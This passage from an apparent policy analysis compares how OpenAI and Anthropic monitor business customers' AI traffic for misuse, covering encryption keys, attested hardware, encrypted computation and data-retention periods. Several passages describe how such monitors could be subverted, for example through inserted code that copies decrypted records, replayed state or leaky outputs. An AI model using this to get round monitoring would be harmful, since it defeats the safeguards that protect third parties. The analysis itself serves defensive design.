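After that, the stored data is effectively "shredded", in OpenAI's word. Attaching a new key does not bring it back, and OpenAI advises customers to try revocation only in a test environment. An API customer that revokes its key can no longer download earlier batch files, use its earlier fine-tuned models or refer to stored responses. A bank that wants to stop the safety reviewer from reading its records may therefore have to give up a model it paid to fine-tune, unless it keeps the records and the model under different keys or projects.

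Revoking a key does not recall an alert that the reviewer has already sent, delete a risk score that OpenAI counts as metadata, or erase decrypted text that the bank's staff or an intruder has already copied.

### Private Retention with PSP

Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the encrypted records on its own infrastructure instead of the customer's and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law".

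OpenAI can replace zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring with this arrangement for a particular model if it notifies the customer in writing beforehand. It does not have to show that the customer has done anything suspicious. The customer can refuse only by not using the model.

A customer that OpenAI moves to Private Retention should also check whether the functions it uses are eligible. OpenAI lists three of its 28 endpoints as eligible for Private Retention, compared with 13 for ZDR. The three are the two main endpoints for exchanging messages with a model and one called Decisions. Image generation with certain models is eligible for ZDR but not for Private Retention. Hospitals and other customers with a US health-data agreement can still send patient information through the endpoints that the agreement covers, even though OpenAI then retains it.

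The API documentation does not state who holds the keys to these logs and refers customers to Appendix A of the PSP white paper. Customers may not hold them. OpenAI previewed a customer-key option in August but was still developing it in late September, and the older name "Eyes Off" suggests that some form of Private Retention came first. A customer needs a contract that specifies who holds the keys. If OpenAI does, the customer cannot lock the logs and must rely on OpenAI's own controls to keep people out of them.

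If OpenAI can arrange for a person to review the content when the law requires it, then those controls probably allow some way for a person to read the encrypted log, or OpenAI could create one.

### Three strengths of "cannot read"

Companies use "our staff cannot read your data" for three quite different situations.

| Claim | What supports it | What would let staff read the text |
|---|---|---|
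| Staff are not permitted to read | Contracts, internal rules, audits | Someone breaks the rule, or the company changes it |
| Staff have no tool to read | The company gives staff neither the keys nor software for viewing records | An engineer builds a tool, or alters a program that already has access |
| The operator cannot read | Hardware isolates the text, and a key service releases keys only to approved code | A flaw in the hardware, or approved code that leaks |

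The wording of Private Retention, "excluded from human review", supports only the claim that staff are not permitted to read customer content. OpenAI's description of the customer-key option supports the claim that staff have no tool for reading it. OpenAI says its personnel do not have a copy of the keys, "so they cannot access the underlying content". But the automated reviewer can obtain the data keys, and OpenAI's engineers write the reviewer's code. An engineer who could add a line to that code unnoticed could copy each decrypted record to another folder without having a key.

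The weaker claims still have value. A rule backed by audits will deter most employees, and removing the tools prevents casual browsing and many accidents. But a customer can't check either from outside, and neither would stop an intruder who had gained an administrator's powers.

### Keeping the operator out with hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to support an operator's claim that it cannot read customer data. It is a protected area of a processor, or a protected virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts, so an administrator who copies that memory from outside gets scrambled data. Customers cannot see what program is running inside, so they also need remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* uses attestation to identify the code and hardware to prevent unauthorised people from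 altering it, so Meta can limit its service to using the data for a stated purpose.

A misuse detector built this way for the bank could work as follows.

1. The provider builds the detector and publishes its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the code. Changing a threshold in the code from 0.97 to 0.96 would produce a completely different measurement.
2. The provider adds the measurement to a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. Checking that a version is in the log is cheap. In the usual design, a log of a million versions needs a proof of only about 20 fingerprints, since log2(1,000,000) ≈ 20.
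3. A server starts the detector inside a TEE. The hardware measures the code it has loaded.
4. The bank's key service sends the server a random number that it has never used before. The hardware signs a statement containing this number, the measurement, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement.
5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's published certificates, and the measurement against the versions that the bank has approved. If both are right, it encrypts the data key with the TEE's public key and sends it.
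6. The detector decrypts the records inside the TEE, looks for a pattern and lets out only a category and a severity.

If an engineer adds the line that copies records to another folder, the measurement changes and step 5 fails. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same sequence for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The key reaches the protected environment only after attestation succeeds, and the weights are decrypted only in that environment's encrypted memory.

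The bank has to enforce the check, because if its key service would also send the key to an ordinary server, the operator could use an ordinary server instead.

### Designs since Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone to handle. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers it has verified are running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple left out remote log-in tools that would let an administrator inspect a running server, and restricted the servers' logs to fields chosen in advance. Each server discards the request after replying.

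That last feature suits a one-off request, such as summarising an email, but a cross-request detector has to keep information between requests. It can store encrypted records outside the TEE and have the bank's key service release their keys to approved code. However, the operator controls that storage, so it could withhold records or erase a week of evidence by giving the detector last week's copy of its state. Private Cloud Compute largely avoids this problem. The detector needs a tamper-proof counter or a chain of cryptographic fingerprints to detect such changes.

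Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so its users depend on one company for all three. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a framework for commercially available hardware, and its prototype combines Intel's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. The attestation covers both chips, and a customer can verify the roots of trust separately. Most of a language model's computation runs on the graphics processor, so protecting only the main processor would leave the text exposed. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to protect the text. The graphics processor or other AI chip can have built-in protection, or a protected environment on the main processor can act as a bridge to a chip that has none.

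Speed is not the main obstacle to using protected hardware. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language model requests on an H100, and almost none for large models and long texts.

### Do PSP and EFS use such hardware?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on protected hardware, but this does not show that either uses it for cross-request monitoring. OpenAI's August preview of PSP mentions neither TEEs nor attestation. Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference predates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and is about running a model, not reviewing a month of records. The EFS options that Anthropic presented in September 2026 did not include protected hardware.

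OpenAI's instructions for customer-managed keys tell the customer to grant permission to a cloud identity that belongs to OpenAI, such as a named role on Amazon's cloud. Any code running under that identity can request decryption. With attestation, the customer would instead grant permission to a measured version of the code, so the key service could reject a modified detector even if it ran under OpenAI's identity. EKM as documented therefore doesn't show that the operator cannot read the data, though PSP could have further protections of its own.

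A customer can ask whether its own key service can verify an attestation before releasing a key, and where to find the list of approved measurements. Without this check, the customer has to trust the provider's account of what the reviewer does.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Two older ideas from cryptography would, in principle, let a detector work without any machine holding the readable text.

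Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. For example, a toy cipher might encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. The product of 8 and 27 is 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 is also the encryption of 6. Someone can therefore multiply the original numbers without knowing either of them. This cipher is easy to break and handles only multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption also supports addition, which is enough to approximate a classifier. However, each encrypted number is far larger than the original, and errors build up during the calculations, so the software must repeatedly remove them.

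Secure multiparty computation divides each number between computers that different organisations run. To add 12 and 5, the customer could split 12 into 85 and 27, and 5 into 61 and 44, where only the last two digits of any sum are kept. One computer gets 85 and 61 and computes 46. The other gets 27 and 44 and computes 71. Adding these results gives 117, which is shortened to 17, and neither computer has learned anything about the 12 or the 5. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

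Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption were both slow in published tests. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a multiparty system that took about five minutes to produce one token with the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on three computers. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the small language model BERT-base, run under homomorphic encryption, processed 128 tokens in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Screening a million requests of that length a day from one customer would take about 6,900 graphics processors running constantly. Later methods are faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would still require about 69 processors for that customer, and BERT-base is much weaker than the models that the better detectors use.

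The result of a homomorphic calculation is still encrypted, normally under the customer's key, so the provider would rely on the customer to decrypt any alert and pass it on. A dishonest customer could report that there was no alert, so the system would also need proof that the reported result was correct. Multiparty computation protects the text only if the organisations don't pool their shares. If the provider ran all the computers, it could reassemble the text. Providers use similar cryptography for narrower jobs such as private set intersection, where the calculation is a simple comparison.

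### The argument from USENIX Security

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, that safety does not require broad access to customers' data. Tetali says that encryption, TEEs and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that, unlike a policy alone, they give guarantees that outsiders can audit.

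Privacy technology could strengthen safeguards by making customers willing to accept them. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a monitor with full human access catches 80% of campaigns in the traffic it covers, but customers accept it on only half of all traffic. If campaigns are spread evenly, it catches 40% of them overall. A restricted monitor that catches 60% of campaigns in the traffic it covers, and that customers accept on 90% of traffic, catches 54% overall. If the restricted monitor's detection rate fell to 44% or below, it would do no better than the monitor with full access. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case applies to PSP or EFS.

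Tetali concedes difficulties with trust boundaries, operations, appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals are hard because the provider cannot see the text that would clear a customer. Incidents are hard to investigate for a similar reason. If a new version of the detector produced ten times as many alerts, engineers would normally read some of the flagged requests to find out why. With the text sealed, they would have to rely on artificial examples or on customers who volunteer real ones, while the false alarms continued.

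Software updates may be the most serious of these difficulties, because an update can change what the detector looks for. Attestation proves which version is running but doesn't prove that the version is harmless. A changed measurement shows that the software is different, but not whether the provider fixed a fault or added a category. The measurement may not show a change at all if the detector loads its instructions or classifier as ordinary data after the hardware has measured the code. It therefore has to cover the written rules, the thresholds and the model's weights.

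Someone also has to approve each version of the detector. The provider might write an update in three hours to catch a new kind of attack, and a bank might then take three days to review it. If the bank's key service automatically accepts anything in the public log, the update takes effect at once, but the bank can only object afterwards. To keep the detector's rules from attackers, the provider could have an independent auditor read them in confidence and sign each approved version. Urgent updates could be approved quickly and then reviewed in full within days.

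Even when the code is genuine, its output can leak content through free text or the provider's choice of categories. The operator might also run the approved detector many times on different selections of the same records and compare the results, so the code should limit repeated runs. Crash reports and calculation times can also leak information. OpenPCC, a standard introduced in a Cloud Security Alliance announcement (not the similarly named research framework), includes measures against leaks through request timing, payments and metadata. OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images also requires the system to deliberately let a person see them.

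Someone with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat its protections, so customers still depend on whoever guards the building. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes such systems as a real gain for privacy, but notes that users must also trust hardware manufacturers, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring systems.

According to the same essay, The New York Times's lawsuit forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. If the logs had been encrypted with keys that only customers and attested code could use, OpenAI could have produced little more than encrypted data and its own safety signals. The newspaper could still have asked a court to order the customers to decrypt their records. A government might instead order the provider to release a detector that copied out the text. A public log would reveal the new version, but it would protect only customers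 who checked the log and withheld their keys.

The announcement of the OpenPCC standard takes the strictest position, that a service can guarantee nobody will subpoena or steal prompts and responses only if it doesn't store them at all. A detector that compares this week's requests with last week's needs some stored trace of the earlier ones, so it can't offer that guarantee, whatever hardware it runs on.

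## The case for keeping data for a short time

A detector that connects requests needs some stored trace of the earlier ones. In the simplest design, the provider keeps the full text for a fixed period and then deletes it. Anthropic has required this for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even for most customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic requires prompts sent to a Covered Model, and the model's responses, to be kept for 30 days. The rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came under the rule on 9 June, the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Fable and Mythos models with the same number share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners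 can use Mythos.

The rule changed Anthropic's practice only for organisations with ZDR. They normally have to turn on retention to use a Covered Model, but they can do so for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, ZDR then stops applying to that workspace, so Anthropic apparently also keeps the workspace's requests to older models. A bank that wants Fable for one project can limit this by giving the project its own workspace.

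Anthropic has loosened the wording of its rules on staff access since it published *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* in June.

| | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read content | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No such statement |
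| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Content in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Content that its automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires it to keep |

Both versions limit review to a small group of approved people and promise to record every access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs of access to their data. Other customers have to trust Anthropic to check on its own reviewers.

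Anthropic may still prevent copying, since it could have shortened a help page without removing the control. Its white paper *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review* describes the threats to retained data and the company's privacy controls. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* refers customers to that paper for technical details. A customer that cares about copying should ask for the control in its contract, especially because the terms for turning on retention let Anthropic access the data "for safety and security purposes" and don't mention a flag.

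The exception for flagged content matters because Anthropic may keep such content for up to two years. If a customer sends a million requests a month and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of them, then after two years Anthropic could be holding 24,000 harmless requests from that customer, in addition to the latest 30 days of traffic.

As of December 2026, the rule still applies to every ZDR organisation that has not received notice that it may use Fable with ZDR. Some organisations have this temporary exemption while they wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's system for monitoring records in the customer's own cloud storage. The exemption covers a company's own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

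### Five premises

Anthropic has not set out its case as a formal argument, but its published reasons amount to something like this:

1. Some serious misuse shows only across several requests.
2. Derived data, such as scores and categories, misses part of that misuse.
3. Investigators recognise new patterns late, so they have to be able to search earlier traffic.
4. People have to confirm unclear cases and correct the classifiers.
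5. Thirty days of storage under strict access costs customers less than the harm it prevents.

OpenAI accepts the first premise, writing in August that some serious risks "may only become visible across multiple interactions". The experiments with divided tasks also support this premise, although comparing accounts improved detection only modestly when the researchers mixed in realistic amounts of harmless traffic.

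Derived data probably misses some misuse. A running score stays flat when every request looks ordinary, and the monitor that grouped requests by their embeddings still needed the text to make its final decision. However, a request count could have exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, and one fingerprint could have connected the accounts in the Alibaba-linked distillation campaign. Neither provider has published a comparison of the same detector on real traffic with and without stored text, so outsiders can't tell how much more misuse a detector catches when it has the text.

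Even if the text adds a lot, that is a reason to store it somewhere, and EFS also stores it. The argument that the *provider* should store it depends on the other three premises.

### Searching back

A classifier detects patterns that its makers already know about. When they learn of a new one, they can improve the classifier, but they can run it on earlier requests only if the text was kept. Old scores are little help, because the classifier that produced them missed the pattern. Investigators can also search the text for things nobody thought to look for when the requests came in.

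The best evidence for short retention would be a campaign that nobody suspected until someone searched old prompts. None of the cases Anthropic has published clearly fits. The closest began with an outside lead, such as the Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. An investigator who gets a phrase or web domain from a tip can search a month of stored text for every account that used it. Under ZDR, the investigator could only wait for it to appear again, and would miss anyone who had already stopped using it. But Anthropic does not disclose whether it found those accounts through their prompts or through email addresses and payment details, which it would have even under ZDR.

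Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a clear example of late recognition, though it did not involve customers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes apparently the same gap, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. If someone had misused the models at the start of such a gap, a company that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the evidence about ten months before anyone looked.

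The Next Web reports a second failure on those platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of its most capable. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic needed no history to cut off the access, but it needed some record to find out what the contractors had done.

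Ordinary computer security has better-documented cases. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that intruders had been reading its email since mid-May. Its staff noticed them in a log that recorded when someone opened each message. At the time, Microsoft offered that log only with its more expensive plans, so many other customers could not have made the same discovery. Microsoft has not established how the intruders stole the signing key they used, partly because it no longer had logs from the relevant period. It later extended its standard retention of audit logs from 90 to 180 days.

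This case supports keeping searchable records, but the log that exposed the intruders contained no email text. It showed only who had opened what, which was enough because the pattern of access was unusual. A request to an AI model may be unusual only in its text, which a similar log would not record.

The premise is therefore plausible, and experience elsewhere supports it, but Anthropic has not shown how often it has caught anyone by searching stored prompts. It could show this without naming customers by publishing how many of its investigations began with such a search and how old the decisive requests were.

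### Who should review the flags?

A reviewer decides whether a flag was correct and helps engineers learn why the classifier makes mistakes. The customer's staff are usually better placed to judge whether a flag was correct, as with the bank that had hired licensed testers. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic's customers had objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself.

The provider's reviewers are better placed than the customer when the customer is the wrongdoer, or when one attacker uses keys stolen from several companies. In the second case, each company sees only part of the task and may assume a curious employee is responsible.

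Correcting the classifier is harder to hand over. Suppose that Anthropic wants to know what share of its cyber flags are false alarms, to within five percentage points. In the worst case, a standard 95% confidence calculation gives

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

flags that someone has to check. Customers could do this and send back only "correct" or "false alarm", so Anthropic would see no text. The results might show that 60% of the flags were false. They would not show that the classifier mistakes a common network-testing tool for malware, and the engineers need examples to find that out.

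Customers could volunteer examples or write artificial ones with the same feature. This would probably be enough for common mistakes, because an example from one customer can help all the others. It works less well for rare and ambiguous cases, which most need an experienced reviewer. A dishonest customer could also report every flag as false.

Human reviewers are therefore needed, but in most cases they don't have to be Anthropic's staff. The strongest reason to let the provider's staff read content is that, in a small number of severe cases, the customer is a suspect or the evidence is spread over several customers. Even if staff could read content only in those cases, the text would still have to exist when the suspicion arose, though a customer could store it until then.

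### What retention costs the customer

Professional duties mostly restrict who may see a record, and seldom forbid storage outright.

Lawyers in most US states work under some version of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Law firms already keep client files with cloud companies under these rules. It is a bigger problem if a provider's employee opens a privileged memo, because the client may never have agreed to that and an opponent in court might argue that the firm had given up the privilege.

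US health privacy law lets a hospital share patient information with a vendor that signs a contract accepting legal duties to protect that information. Anthropic offers API customers such a contract, and the arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs "rather than requiring immediate deletion". A hospital that insists on zero data retention (ZDR) is therefore probably following its own policy or a promise to patients, not a legal ban on storage.

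Banks handle unannounced mergers and other information that a reader could trade on. But financial rules also require firms to keep some records. US brokers, for example, must keep their business communications for at least three years. A financial firm may not mind a record of its prompts existing, as long as it decides who holds it. This helps explain why customer-held storage appealed to banks.

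The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and Article 5 forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, and preventing misuse can be a legitimate purpose. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overstates the law in writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. But whoever keeps the data has to justify the period, and Anthropic's public justification is weak.

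Storage also gives an intruder more to steal. If an intruder copies a log covering *W* days and then reads new traffic for *L* days before the provider notices, they get *W* + *L* days of requests. If *L* is 14, that is 44 days with a 30-day log and 21 days with a seven-day log. Even with ZDR, it is 14 days, because the intruder can read requests as they arrive.

### The 2025 preservation order

A court can prevent a provider from deleting data on schedule. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers wanted evidence of how people used ChatGPT to access their articles, and argued that users who had done so might delete their chats.

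The order covered chats that users had deleted. It affected people on ChatGPT's consumer plans and API customers without ZDR, almost none of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. By then, it had held a chat that a user deleted on 14 May for 135 days, and it continued to store some of the data from those months. A law firm that had told its clients "the provider deletes everything after 30 days" would have been wrong for reasons that neither the firm nor OpenAI could control.

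The best argument for not storing content with a provider at all is that a court can suspend deletion for millions of people at once. Strict access rules and tamper-proof logs protect against curious employees, but they don't prevent such an order. Having customers store the content themselves reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a court can also order a customer, such as a bank, to preserve records.

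### Why 30 days?

Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued in September for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but did not argue that 30 days is necessary.

The table compares retention periods by how much of a past incident would still be on file if someone noticed it only on its last day, assuming the activity was spread evenly over time.

| Incident | Length | 7-day log | 30-day log | 90-day log |
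|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with one company's stolen API key | About 21 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | About 30 days | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Alibaba-linked distillation, May to July | About 92 days | 8% | 33% | 98% |
| Anthropic's classifier gap | About 335 days | 2% | 9% | 27% |

In these cases, keeping data for 30 days is much better than keeping it for seven, and extending that to 90 days helps only with the longest incidents. Investigators may also not need data from the whole incident. A third of the distillation campaign would have been about 50 million exchanges, more than enough to show what the operators were doing.

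However, the comparison is biased towards 30 days, because it includes only campaigns that Anthropic caught with the records it had. A group that made one careful request every six weeks would be harder to catch with a 30-day log, so it is less likely to be in the table. The table alone is therefore not enough to choose a retention period.

The 30-day period probably owes more to convention than to calculation. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers' lawyers already knew the figure. A provider could choose more carefully by measuring how old the earliest useful request was in past investigations. If nine in ten were less than 12 days old, keeping everyone's data for 30 days would be hard to justify. The provider could also keep all traffic for seven days and extend the period only for accounts that began to look suspicious, although this would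 lose the early requests of anyone who looked innocent for the first week.

### The change of September 2026

Some customers supported the rule at first. In early June Anthropic published statements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Stripe's security chief praised the company for "transparency into data handling and retention". By 1 September Stripe was endorsing EFS because it would keep the logs in Stripe's own cloud environment.

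Others resisted the rule. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models and that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt them. On 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced EFS and offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until EFS was ready.

Commercial pressure surely played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its own system for monitoring ZDR customers, 13 days earlier. In August, Anthropic had warned in its risk report that the retention rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

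Retention may still have been useful. Customers bear the paperwork and risk, while most of the benefit goes to people who took no part in the negotiations, such as those at a hospital that an extortionist would otherwise have attacked. A company can sensibly refuse a safeguard that does more good than harm overall if the company bears the harm and others get the benefit.

Anthropic still relies on stored text, which EFS only moves to the customer's storage. The change shows that the company found a form of storage that large customers would accept. It also weakens the claim that the provider must hold the text, at least for customers Anthropic has vetted.

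The temporary exemption is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that retention was "essential". Between 1 September and late November, exempt companies could use Fable with neither 30-day retention nor EFS. Anthropic must have judged this risk acceptable for companies that it knew and that used the model internally. That judgement is reasonable for misuse by employees, but less so for stolen keys, because a large company's key is worth stealing and Anthropic cites credential theft as a reason for monitoring. Anthropic has not reported whether misuse through exempt accounts increased. This would be useful evidence about what retention achieves, although it would not include undetected misuse.

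### OpenAI's Safety Retention

OpenAI presents PSP as a way to serve its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. But OpenAI also reserves the right to keep content and let its staff read it, which is what Anthropic's customers objected to.

This is Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose on specific customers, after written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

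OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only under a strict condition, but it may then keep anything that its classifiers detect as potentially violating its usage policies or the customer's agreement. This could include a minor violation unrelated to the severe risk. OpenAI's description of the arrangement includes no time limit and no promise to restrict access to a small group of approved reviewers or to log what they read. Anthropic's published rule gives customers more protection on these points.

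Safety Retention is also narrower because it covers only flagged content from customers OpenAI has notified, whereas Anthropic's rule covers all traffic to a Covered Model from everyone who is not exempt. The narrower scope is much better for ordinary customers' privacy, but it makes Safety Retention less useful to investigators. They cannot search requests from before the notice, except any that PSP had already stored, or later requests that the classifiers missed. A dishonest customer who receives the notice can also stop or go elsewhere.

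By reserving this power, OpenAI concedes that a person will sometimes need to read the text because automated review and a category label are not enough. It agrees with Anthropic about the severe cases but disagrees about how many customers' content should be kept in advance.

The difference is even smaller for customers on ordinary API terms, since OpenAI logs their content for up to 30 days by default. For ZDR customers, both companies now offer monitoring in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software reads it. Both companies still rely on stored content, and they differ mainly over who holds it and when the provider's staff may open it.
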